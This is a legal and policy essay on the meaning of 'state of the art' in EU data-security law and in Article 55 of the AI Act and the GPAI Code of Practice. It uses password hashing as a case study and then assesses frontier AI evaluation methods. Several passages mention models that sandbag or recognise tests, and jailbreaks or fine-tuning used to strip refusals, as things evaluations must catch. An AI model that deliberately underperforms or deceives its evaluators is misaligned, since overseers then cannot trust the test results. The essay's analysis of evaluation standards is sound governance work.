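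Organisations must therefore consider the state of the art, but not all of them must reach it. The state of the art in encryption is the same for a tennis club with a list of its members' phone numbers as for a clinic with psychiatric records. The club can probably use less than that because a leak would do little harm, but the clinic would need a very good reason to do so.

On the usual reading, which Schmitz defends, a high price does not change what the state of the art is, but may excuse an organisation from using it, because the organisation's measures need only be proportionate. The organisation therefore has to identify the best measure first, even if it can't afford it, and then explain why something cheaper is good enough. If cost were part of the definition, the organisation could skip the first step.

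Schmitz mentions the case of a single vendor that owns the best tool and offers it to competitors only on abusive terms. One may argue that such a tool is not really "available".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has limited how far organisations can rely on cost. Under its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), a controller need not spend a disproportionate amount when a cheaper measure is also effective. But while a controller may consider cost when deciding how to protect data, it may not use cost as a reason to leave them unprotected, and the processing must respect the GDPR's principles whatever that costs. An organisation that cannot afford adequate protection should presumably not process the data at all.

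Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. It lists the same factors as Article 32 but covers all of the GDPR's principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary. The duty applies both when the controller chooses its methods and during the processing itself, so a controller that installed an excellent system in 2018 can be in breach today without having changed anything. The EDPB warns that a measure may stop being adequate as technology advances, and that a controller that fails to keep up may no longer comply. It applies the same idea to organisational measures, such as staff training.

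The EU's network security directives impose a similar duty on operators of essential services, such as power companies, and some digital businesses. The NIS Directive of 2016 required them to ensure security appropriate to the risk, "having regard to the state of the art". It mentioned cost only in a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, which warned against disproportionate burdens. Its successor, NIS2, mentions cost in the article itself, alongside the state of the art and relevant technical standards.

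### What a court has to examine

In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and that personal data from the agency were online. The breach affected more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. The administrative court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

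She probably could not have proved it, since only the agency knew what its security had been. The Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a commentary in a data protection journal, calls this the first judgment specifically about those requirements.

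The CJEU held that a data breach does not by itself prove that a controller's security measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage risk but does not require them to eliminate it. If every successful attack proved a violation, the controller's duty to demonstrate that its measures were appropriate would make no sense.

But the controller bears the burden of proof, even when a victim sues for damages. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the security was inadequate. A controller that cannot explain its choices may therefore lose even if its security was good.

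The court also described a two-stage assessment of the measures. A judge first identifies the risks of the particular processing, including how likely and severe they are. The judge then asks whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, taking into account the state of the art, cost and the other factors in Article 32. The controller has some discretion, but the judge must look beyond its plans to what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what they achieved in practice.

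According to SCL, an organisation for technology lawyers, the Advocate General had proposed weighing the interests of the people affected against the controller's economic interests and "technological capacity". That might have made the duty more lenient for less skilled controllers. In its answer on this point, the court mentioned cost but not capacity, which fits better with the view that the state of the art is objective.

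The Bulgarian judges had also asked whether an expert's report was necessary and sufficient to settle the matter. The CJEU said that a report is not always necessary or sufficient. It may be unnecessary if, for example, an independent authority has recently reviewed the same security measures. When there is a report, the judge must still make an objective assessment instead of simply adopting the expert's conclusion.

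The CJEU applied the same reasoning in *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21) in January 2024. A customer had bought an appliance from a German electronics shop and signed documents that included his income and bank details. At the collection counter another customer jumped the queue, and the staff gave him the first customer's appliance and documents. An employee got them back within half an hour. The court said that a mistake like this may indicate poor organisation, but does not prove it. The shop must be able to present evidence that its measures were appropriate, and the judge must consider all of it.

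Neither ruling identifies the state of the art. The Bulgarian judges still had to decide what security a tax agency should have had in 2019, and the CJEU left most questions of evidence to national law.

### Where organisations look for the answer

The EDPB's guidelines define the state of the art only in a footnote, which says that the Kalkar ruling "may provide the foundation" for defining it objectively, as the technology on the market that is most effective in achieving the objectives. This gives the three-level scale some official support in EU law. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EDPB was writing only about the GDPR.

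Companies need more than a definition to decide which encryption to buy, so the neighbouring footnotes link to a handbook by TeleTrusT, the German IT security association. TeleTrusT set up a task force in 2015, when a new German law on IT security required some companies to follow the state of the art without defining it. The handbook's first edition appeared in 2016. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later worked with TeleTrusT on an English version, which ENISA presented in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* as a guide for companies throughout the EU.

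The latest edition is from 2025. Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that this edition covers new measures against attacks on AI systems, as well as older measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication (for example, logging in with a password and a code from a phone).

TeleTrusT (2023) explains the method in the previous edition. The association asks simple questions about how far experts recognise a measure and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each level of the scale, and each answer needs a justification. The answers earn points, and the average determines where the measure goes on a chart, with recognition on one axis and proof in practice on the other. Security experts review each contribution anonymously before a panel accepts or rejects it.

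On this chart, a measure following the life cycle that Schmitz cites crosses a vertical line when it reaches the market, moves towards the upper right corner as it becomes standardised, and drops to the bottom if experts stop recognising it. UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a presentation by an Austrian firm that contributes to the handbook, gives multi-factor authentication as an example of the state of the art. An invented example puts post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers, just short of the state of the art.

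The chart does not quite match TeleTrusT's definition of the state of the art, which is the best performance available on the market. Its two axes show acceptance and experience, so two rival products could score the same even if one were much more effective. Read literally, the method also classifies a new measure as state of the art when it goes on sale, whether or not it is better than the old ones. The handbook assumes that each measure is suitable for its purpose and does not check this for individual cases.

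TeleTrusT calls the handbook a "starting point" that cannot replace legal or technical advice. The handbook leaves out cost because that depends on the organisation. Following it is voluntary, but according to Clyde & Co, auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, and courts will probably rely on it when judging whether a company has complied with Article 32.

### Who benefits from a high standard

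Most of the handbook's contributors work for companies that sell security products or advice. The 2023 edition names 34 contributors, only one with a university affiliation. Two work for CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack, and the handbook has a chapter on that type of software. Some of its criteria for choosing products, such as the requirement that the manufacturer's finances guarantee further development, also favor established firms. TeleTrusT (2025) lists "Stand der Technik", with the addition "in IT security", among its registered trademarks.

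Schmitz worries about industry authors for a different reason. In Germany, operators of critical infrastructure can propose security standards for their own sector, and a government agency, the BSI, decides whether to approve them. She points out that industry associations want approval for what they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art, and that they may not disclose how they chose it. TeleTrusT makes the same complaint about the first of these standards, for water companies, saying it is unclear what criteria its authors used to select the measures or what criteria the BSI used to approve them.

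The two kinds of author have opposite interests. A water company saves money if the standard is low, while a security vendor earns more if it is high. If the handbook is biased, it probably sets the standard too high. CyberCompare, a TeleTrusT member that reviews security products, provides some evidence of this. In its newsletter on the 2025 edition, it found that some measures go far beyond what insurers usually require, and it recommended using the handbook to argue for bigger security budgets.

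TeleTrusT can reply that it publishes its method, uses anonymous reviewers and invites public comment. These measures help prevent one vendor from promoting its own product, but they are less effective against an interest that nearly all the authors share. A better safeguard is that the handbook is not conclusive. The EDPB tells controllers to consider recognised standards that offer a high level of protection, but also to check whether the measures suit their own processing. A judge can also reject the handbook's assessment.

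### A password method from research to obsolescence

Password storage shows how a method moves along the scale. A careful company stores hashes of its customers' passwords instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When a customer logs in, the company hashes the password they enter and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords and hash each guess until one matches.

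To make guessing harder, the company can add a different random value, called a salt, to each password, so that the thief has to attack every account separately. It can also repeat the calculation many times, which customers hardly notice but which slows down a thief who wants to make billions of guesses.

In 1992 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published MD5, a fast, general-purpose hash function. A few years later, the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp used it to build md5crypt, which added a salt and a thousand repetitions. If Article 32 had applied throughout, md5crypt's career might have looked like this:

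| Date | Event | Status of md5crypt |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Rivest publishes MD5 | Not yet invented; its basis is research |
| Mid-1990s | The FreeBSD operating system includes md5crypt | State of the art |
| Early 2000s | Many Linux systems use it by default | Generally accepted rule |
| June 2012 | Kamp announces that it is no longer safe | Obsolete |

By the early 2000s, companies could use a better method, bcrypt, which Niels Provos and David Mazières had presented in 1999. It let users increase the amount of calculation as computers became faster. A company that chose md5crypt in 2002 was doing what most practitioners did, so it would have met the lowest level of the scale but not the state of the art. Because bcrypt was free, the company could hardly have used cost as a justification, except for the work of switching.

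MD5 also had a mathematical weakness. Vumetric's *French Electricity Provider Fined for Storing Users’ Passwords with Weak MD5 Algorithm* (2022) reports that experts have considered it broken since December 2008 because of collision attacks, in which an attacker creates two inputs with the same hash. But a thief who is guessing passwords doesn't need collisions. Faster hardware was enough to make md5crypt unsafe, without anyone finding a new flaw in it. Kamp explained in 2012 that ordinary graphics cards could test nearly a million passwords a second.

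The same thing is happening to bcrypt, more slowly. Argon2, a newer method, won an international password hashing competition in 2015. It needs a lot of memory, which makes guessing passwords with graphics cards more expensive. Today, Argon2 is arguably the state of the art and bcrypt a generally accepted rule.

A company that wants to switch also cannot recalculate the old hashes directly, because it does not know the passwords. It has to wait for customers to log in, or run the new calculation on the old hashes. Outdated hashes can therefore remain in use for years after a company has officially replaced them.

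### Two French fines

On 24 November 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the electricity company EDF €600,000, as it announced in *Commercial prospecting and rights of individuals*. In July of that year, ten years after Kamp's warning, EDF was still using MD5 for passwords, 25,800 of them according to the security company Sophos. EDF argued that it mostly used a stronger hash function, SHA-512. It had properly salted and hashed 11.2 million passwords, but it had stored those of about 2.4 million other customers without a salt, and CNIL fined it even though it had corrected the problem.

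In the same month, CNIL fined the chat service Discord €800,000, partly because it did not require strong passwords. New users could choose one with only six characters.

These fines also covered other violations, so they do not show how large a fine for weak security alone would be. According to the EDPB's *Commercial prospecting and rights of individuals* (2022), EDF had also broken the rules on consent to marketing emails and on informing people about their data. Discord had kept inactive users' data for too long.

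These were also easy cases. Unix systems already salted passwords in the 1970s, so EDF had neglected a precaution that was decades old. CNIL could find the security inadequate without deciding which method was the best available. A fine for using bcrypt instead of Argon2 would have revealed more about the difference between the state of the art and the accepted rules, because the company could have replied that bcrypt was respectable and widely used.

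### What carries over to AI evaluation

A court could examine an AI evaluation in much the way the CJEU described. If a criminal used a model to do something that its provider had said it could not do, this would not by itself prove that the evaluation was inadequate. The court would have to look at which tests the provider ran and how well it ran them, not just at its written testing policy. (Who would have to prove what under the AI Act is a separate question.)

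Md5crypt became unsafe because attackers got better hardware. In much the same way, a model evaluation can become inadequate because models improve or users learn to get more out of them. In either case, an organisation that keeps using the same method does worse every year.

Article 55 is worded more strictly than the GDPR because it requires evaluation tools to reflect the state of the art, not just take it into account. The greater difficulty is that AI evaluation lacks much of what has made the standard workable in data security.

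TeleTrusT can say roughly when a security measure became available, because vendors sell it to thousands of customers. Many AI evaluation methods are research code or tools that a provider has built for its own use, so it is less clear when they become available to everyone else. A provider can hardly be expected to match a competitor's secret test. This problem is a more extreme version of Schmitz's single-vendor example.

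Security experts have also learned from decades of incidents. When thieves publish a stolen database, anyone can measure how many of the passwords they can recover and use the results to compare hashing methods. If an AI evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody uses that ability. Testing is meant to prevent such cases, so waiting for enough of them to show which tests work would defeat its purpose.

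It also matters who decides that a method is good. Thousands of organisations have to store passwords, and many independent practitioners compare ways of doing it. Far fewer companies develop the most capable AI models, and those companies have much of the expertise in testing them but also have to comply with the standard. Like the water companies, they save money if the standard is low, and there is no comparably large industry of evaluation vendors pushing for a higher one.

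Even the security industry has been slow to agree on penetration testing, the practice most like adversarial testing of AI models. In a penetration test, experts look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. The 2025 handbook gave the subject a single sentence, which CyberCompare took as a sign that the industry was still divided about it. In 2026, TeleTrusT published separate guidance that aimed to create a common understanding of how to plan and carry out such tests.

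## What does the AI Act demand when evaluations must reflect the state of the art?

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act is stricter than the GDPR because it requires a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

Legislators left this wording unchanged when they passed the Digital Omnibus in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to Article 55, and the amendments in the Council of the European Union's version go straight from Article 50 to Article 56. Legislators did rewrite part of Article 25, on what suppliers owe the providers of high-risk systems, but they kept the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" there. The Act therefore still uses two different phrases, although nothing suggests that anyone reconsidered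 the difference.

### What has to be state of the art

In Article 55(1)(a), "reflecting the state of the art" describes "protocols and tools". A protocol sets the procedure for a test, including which tasks the model gets, how many attempts it has and who scores the answers. Tools include benchmarks and the software that runs them. The standard therefore applies to the method of testing and not to the result, so an evaluation can meet it even if it finds that the model is very dangerous.

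Of the four duties in Article 55(1), only evaluation must reflect the state of the art. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention the state of the art, and Article 55(1)(d) requires only "an adequate level" of cybersecurity.

"Reflecting" is better read as describing the protocols as well as the tools. If it described only the tools, a provider could comply by running an old protocol with new software. But the token budget is part of the protocol, and AISI's cybersecurity results show that a small budget can hide an ability however good the software is. The tools-only reading also fits poorly with the article's stated purpose of identifying and mitigating systemic risks.

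The words "in accordance with" also require the provider to follow the protocol. A provider that adopts an excellent protocol but cuts the runs short to meet a release date has not evaluated its model in accordance with that protocol.

"Reflecting" is a looser word than "meeting" or "using", and probably leaves some room for judgment. A provider can presumably adapt a published method to its own model without copying every detail. But "reflecting" is stricter than the GDPR's requirement to take the state of the art into account, because a company can consider the state of the art and then reject it, and a provider that does so is not using tools that reflect it.

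### Cost and proportionality

Article 55 has no clause about cost, so its wording does not let a provider justify a weak test by showing that a better one was expensive.

Article 56(2)(d) sets a proportionality requirement for measures in codes of practice. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must aim to ensure that these codes cover measures for assessing and managing systemic risks. The measures must be "proportionate to the risks" and take their severity and probability into account.

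This is a poor substitute for a cost clause. It guides the people who oversee the codes, not the providers, and it compares a measure with the risk, not with the company's budget. A provider whose model poses little risk might get away with a shorter test, but a struggling company with a dangerous model gets no discount. (Article 56(5) does allow for differences in size and capacity, but only in reporting commitments and performance indicators.)

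The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) stated that measures should be suitable and necessary for their purpose and should not impose an excessive burden, which would have let providers argue about cost. The final Code's recital on proportionality mentions only the risks and applies the principle mainly to the level of detail in documents and reports.

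Providers can still invoke proportionality, a general principle of EU law that binds the Commission when it enforces the Act. If a provider spent €1 million on a good test but declined to spend €50 million on a marginally better one, a court would probably hesitate to uphold a large fine. Article 55 itself would not excuse that choice, so the provider would have to rely on the general principle.

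### "Standardised" against "state of the art"

Standardising a method takes time and agreement, while the state of the art keeps changing. According to interface, a European think tank on technology policy, the European standards bodies that would normally specify the details can take years to do so.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* reports that benchmarks used to drive progress for years but now last only months before models score too high for the results to be informative. It cites Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. He advises that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark when it comes out, and he calls a benchmark on which they already score 80% "already dead". A committee that took three years to agree on a set of questions would probably finish after models had learned to answer them.

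If the two requirements were incompatible, no provider could comply, so a court would look for a reading that gives effect to both. "Standardised" cannot mean that the protocol must come from a harmonised standard, because Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act refers to harmonised standards separately and explains how providers can demonstrate compliance until one exists.

A more plausible reading is that a protocol is standardised if the evaluator writes it down before the test and applies it the same way to every model, so that others can repeat the test and compare the results. A single company can do this, though the requirement to reflect the state of the art rules out standardising a bad test. A stricter reading would require several providers to share the same protocol. This would help the AI Office compare their models, but it would bring back much of the delay.

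The conflict is smaller if evaluators standardise the procedure instead of the questions. A protocol could require them to keep doubling the token budget until the model's score stops rising, and to report the score at each budget. This requirement could stay the same for years while the tasks became harder and the budgets grew.

Adversarial testing is harder to standardise because testers are looking for unexpected behaviour, and a strict script would get in their way. Article 55 still includes it in the evaluation, so protocols presumably have to standardise the arrangements for the testing, such as the testers' qualifications, their access to the model, the time they get and how they record their findings.

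### The Code's own ladder

The Act does not define "state of the art". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines it, in the glossary of its Safety and Security chapter, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time for assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

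The glossary also defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it belongs to best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" methods beyond the state of the art.

These entries form three ascending levels. An appropriate measure can be at any level, depending on the risk, so "appropriate" is not itself a level.

| Code of Practice | Nearest level on the three-level scale | Main difference |
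|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Generally accepted rules of technology | Only providers' opinions count, and they must consider the method the best |
| State of the art | State of the art | The Code does not require a method to be available or ready for practical use |
| More innovative methods | State of science and technology | The Code never requires a method that does not exist |

The generally accepted rules depend on practitioners as a whole, but under the Code, best practice depends only on the companies that provide the most capable models. Government institutes such as AISI, university researchers and independent evaluators do not help determine it, however many models they test.

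In another respect, the Code's lowest rung is more demanding, because providers have to accept a method as the best, not just as good enough. In the cold store example, the 60-second sensor was a generally accepted rule because engineers were satisfied with it. Many of them might still have named the optical sensor if asked which was best.

The Code's middle rung is higher than the usual reading of the middle level. Unlike the German definition, the Code's does not require a method to be available or proven suitable for practical use, and the forefront of research could include a paper published last month. The Code's standard is also much higher than the definition in EN 45020, the standards bodies' vocabulary, which covers only consolidated findings.

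The Code's definition is less demanding than the state of science and technology, which can require the impossible. A provider can reach the forefront of research by using something that researchers have already developed. It is harder to imagine what belongs in the Code's highest level, since little can be ahead of the forefront. Perhaps it is for methods that a provider has invented but not yet shared.

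The ladders also differ in whether a method can be on two levels at once. If every cold store installed the optical sensor and nobody invented a better one, the sensor would be both a generally accepted rule and the state of the art. But under the Code, the state of the art "goes beyond" best practice, so read literally, a method can't be both best practice and the state of the art.

### What signatories promise

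Signatories' central promise, in Measure 3.2, is to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. The Code lists possible methods, from simple question sets to human uplift studies and simulations, but does not prescribe a benchmark or a passing score. It does require some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

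The promise covers the full risk assessment that a provider carries out before placing a model on the market and repeats after certain later changes. The lighter checks that providers run during development, such as automated tests at set points in training, do not have to meet the same standard.

Appendix 3.2 applies the standard to elicitation. Signatories will use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the test understates the model's abilities or that the model deceives the evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging). The techniques include giving the model more computing power and better tools, and training it further for the test.

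The appendix also requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under consideration, and to give the model tools like those its customers are likely to use. This minimum is easier to apply than "the forefront of relevant research". If the scenario involves a criminal group that would pay for 50 million tokens per attempt, evaluators can tell without surveying the literature that a test with one million tokens is inadequate. However, providers write the scenarios, so a company that considers only misuse by amateurs can set itself a low minimum, although the Code does require the scenarios to be appropriate.

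Appendix 3.3 covers tests of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Signatories will use at least state-of-the-art techniques, and consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them and how likely they are to weaken. The tests must include attacks, such as jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model does not refuse it) and further training that removes the refusals. How thorough the tests must be depends on how much the provider relies on the safeguards. For example, a provider that admits its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but argues that the model always refuses, must test the refusals thoroughly because its safety case depends on them.

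The Code also uses the phrase where the Act does not. Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art methods to model and estimate risks, and to have a state-of-the-art framework describing their whole approach to safety. The European Commission maintains in its questions and answers on the Code that it neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. That can be true of these clauses only if properly assessing systemic risks already requires the state of the art.

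Some of the Code's most useful requirements do not mention the state of the art, so an official can check them without deciding where the forefront of research is. Evaluators should have enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods), enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

### Exceptions and reasons

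Recital (a) of the Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. For example, a provider does not need cutting-edge research to establish that a text-only model cannot imitate a politician's voice. Few cases will be so easy, because the providers in question have some of the most capable models in the world, and a model may fail a weak test because of flaws in the test rather than a lack of capability. Measure 3.2 also contains no such exception, and a recital normally helps to interpret a rule rather than create an exception to it.

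Under Recital (f), if a provider can demonstrate equal or superior safety through more efficient alternative means, others should recognise this as advancing the state of the art. The wording differs from the March 2025 draft by Oliver and colleagues, which called for providers to "compete in and advance" the state of the art and to get credit for "less burdensome" approaches. Both versions allow a provider to use a cheaper method only if the result is at least as good.

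Suppose the best available test of hacking skills has 2,000 tasks and takes six weeks, and a provider thinks that 200 well-chosen tasks would reveal just as much. It could run both versions on a range of older models, including some known to be good at hacking. The provider would have a strong argument for using the short version if it led to the same conclusion as the long one every time. A short version that missed abilities the long one found would save money but reveal less.

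Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, and to be able to justify the choice if the AI Office asks. They do not have to keep the reasons in one place until then. In their reports to the AI Office, signatories must also explain how they elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

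This clause probably does the most to make the standard workable. An official who cannot say which method is best can still ask which alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them. The CJEU took a similar approach to data security when it required controllers to show that their measures were appropriate. But the Code does not define an adequate justification, and a company with capable lawyers can produce a plausible one for almost any method.

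### How the required level rises

Oddly, the Code's definitions allow best practice to fall short of the state of the art. Suppose all six companies that provide models with systemic risk consider method A the best way to measure hacking skills, which makes it best practice. A university group then publishes method B, which reveals abilities that method A misses, and several other laboratories reproduce the result. Method B is now the state of the art, and signatories have to use it or something at least as good.

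Within a year, all six companies have switched to method B and agree that it is the best, which makes it best practice. But the state of the art goes beyond best practice, so method B no longer meets that standard.

| Event | Required by the Code, read literally | Required by the middle level of the three-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories confirm that method B is better than method A | Method B | Method B |
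| All six companies adopt method B | Something better than method B | Method B |
| Researchers develop a still better method C | Method C | Method C |

Under German law, method B would remain the state of the art until someone developed a better method, however many companies used it. Under a literal reading of the Code, method B stops being the state of the art once it is widely used. If method C does not exist yet, all six companies are then breaking their promise only because they all adopted method B.

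The definition also leaves unclear how many providers must accept a method before it counts as best practice. Acceptance "amongst providers" could mean acceptance by all of them, most of them or the leading few. The industry is so small that one company's opinion can determine whether a method qualifies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the full Code, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter alone, but notes that only a small number of providers have models to which this chapter applies.

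Outsiders may not know what these companies accept. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages from leading companies' public documents relevant to each measure in the Code's March 2025 draft. This is a sensible way to find out what companies promise and report, but a company may report using a method because it considers it the best available or only because it is cheap and familiar.

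Providers could not keep the requirement low by refusing to accept demanding methods as best practice, because the state of the art also depends on research. Method B would still be at the forefront, and they would still have to use it. However, the literal reading would give providers a reason never to admit that method B is the best, since if enough of them did, the requirement would move beyond it. That would be unfortunate, because the Code encourages providers to share their evaluation methods.

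### A useful ratchet or an unreachable target?

A rising requirement makes sense because models improve whether or not the tests do. If the law required only what providers already accept, all of them could fall behind together and still comply, as the cold stores did when they used the same sensor for twenty years. A few companies could easily settle into this habit to save money on tests, but a requirement that stays ahead of them makes it pointless. It also gives an advantage to a company that develops a better test, because its competitors have to catch up. The AI Office plans to review the Code's text at least every two years, and the Code's references to the state of the art can raise the requirement between reviews.

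On the other side, the purpose of a rule is to tell people what to do, and nobody can follow one that becomes stricter whenever everybody meets it. If every signatory were technically in breach, the AI Office could choose which ones to pursue, and the companies would depend on its goodwill. A new method is also not necessarily a good one, and Marburger excluded untested hypotheses even from the highest level of the German scale. Frequent changes of method would make it hard to tell whether a new model was more dangerous than its predecessor or had just been tested with a better method. A provider might also start a careful evaluation with the best method in March and find that a better one had been published in April.

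These objections are strong against the literal reading, but a less literal reading can answer most of them. Under Recital (i), the Code is to be interpreted in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Punishing six companies because they all use the best existing method would not serve that objective. It is better to read "goes beyond best practice" as a description of where the forefront usually is than as a condition every method must meet. The required level would then rise when a better method appeared, not when the current one spread. This would keep most of the benefit of the ratchet, because the gains in reliability come from better methods.

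The Code can also exclude immature research. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour". Their results must be accurate within the test, a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it, and reproducible. A method that nobody has checked is unlikely to meet these conditions, which serve much the same purpose as the German requirement that experiments show a method to be suitable.

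On this reading, the Code's state of the art is only slightly above the middle level of the three-level scale. A technique that two laboratories have reproduced would probably count, even if using it still requires a researcher's help and no company sells it.

The Code does not set a date for deciding which methods count as state of the art, though it would be fair to judge an evaluation by those that existed when it began. The closest rule requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and to keep them at least state of the art. A provider that wants comparable results can run the old test alongside the new one, at extra cost.

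### What following the Code proves

The Code is voluntary, and following it gives a provider a good argument that it has complied with the Act, but not proof. According to its list of objectives, the Code is a guide to demonstrating compliance, but adherence is not "conclusive evidence". A recital in the Digital Omnibus states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard does grant that presumption, so a provider that follows one is treated as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

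The Commission and the AI Board have both confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, which makes supervision more predictable. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, notes that adherence may also reduce a fine. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, but this leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

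The glossary defines "state of the art" only for one chapter of the Code, not for the Act. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers, civil society and governments. The Court of Justice might find the definition helpful, but it would still have to interpret Article 55 for itself.

A provider could therefore comply with only one of the two texts. It could keep every promise in the Code and still breach Article 55 of the Act if the court found its protocols outdated. It could also comply with the Act by using the most effective method available, but break its promise under the Code by overlooking some new research. In that case, the Commission would presumably have no grounds for a fine, since the Commission itself says the Code does not impose obligations.

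If the Code adds nothing to the Act, its standard for the state of the art cannot be higher than the one in Article 55. So either Article 55 requires evaluations at the forefront of research, or the Code's glossary sets a lower standard than it appears to. The second is more likely, because Article 55 also requires standardised protocols and tools, and methods at the forefront of research are seldom standardised.

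### Providers that do not sign

Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells companies that have not signed the Code to report how they intend to comply. These companies may also receive more requests for information than signatories do. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not identify a legal basis for expecting such reports from a company that the AI Office has not asked for information. The guidelines are not legally binding, but ignoring them would harm a company's relationship with its supervisor from the start.

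A company that does not adhere to the Code has to satisfy the wording of Article 55 directly, without the Code's guidance on elicitation, staffing and time. It must present its protocols, explain in what sense they are standardised, and show that it did not pass over a more effective available method. It does not have to show that its methods go beyond best practice or are at the forefront of research.

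The alternative means must be adequate but need not be identical to those in the Code. Officials will probably still compare them with what signatories do, since the Code is the most detailed description they have of a good evaluation. Meta, which is not on the Commission's list of signatories, could have to explain why it departed from the Code even though it never agreed to follow it. xAI avoided this problem for model evaluation by signing the Safety and Security chapter, but it must demonstrate alternative means of meeting its transparency and copyright duties.

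## Does frontier AI evaluation have a state of the art?

Researchers have shown which methods reveal the most for some parts of AI evaluation, and any well-funded developer can use those methods. Nobody has a reliable method for other parts, such as catching a model that deliberately underperforms. The table rates five practices, as evaluators followed them in 2025 and 2026, on the three-level scale rather than by the Code's own definition.

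| Practice | Place on the three-level scale | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmarks | Generally accepted rules of technology | Nearly everyone uses them, but better tests of danger exist |
| Agent task suites | State of the art | They resemble real attacks, but models outgrow them within months |
| Controlled trials of human uplift | State of the art for biological risk | They measure the danger most directly, but few people run them |
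| Elicitation by fine-tuning and added compute | State of the art | It reveals abilities that weaker tests miss, but many developers do not report it |
| Checks for models that recognise a test or underperform in it | Mostly state of science and technology | Researchers agree on the need but have no reliable method |

### Whose practice counts

The lowest level depends on what most practitioners do, so it matters who counts as a practitioner. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. In the median paper, the models trailed the best one publicly available at the time of testing by 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. That gap is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from a higher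 tier.

The true gap may be smaller, because most papers do not give the date of testing and the researchers had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that do give it, the median gap was 3.52 points. But the reporting was poor. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, and only 21% of the full-text papers on them disclosed whether this feature was on.

If all these researchers count, accepted practice is to test a model that is already out of date and leave out important settings. A court would more likely look at the people who test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. They work for the large developers, government institutes such as AISI and some independent groups. Their practice is better, but "most practitioners" then means people at a few organisations.

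### Question-and-answer benchmarks

The best-known benchmark of this kind is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. MMLU went from research to accepted practice to obsolescence in about five years, much faster than md5crypt did.

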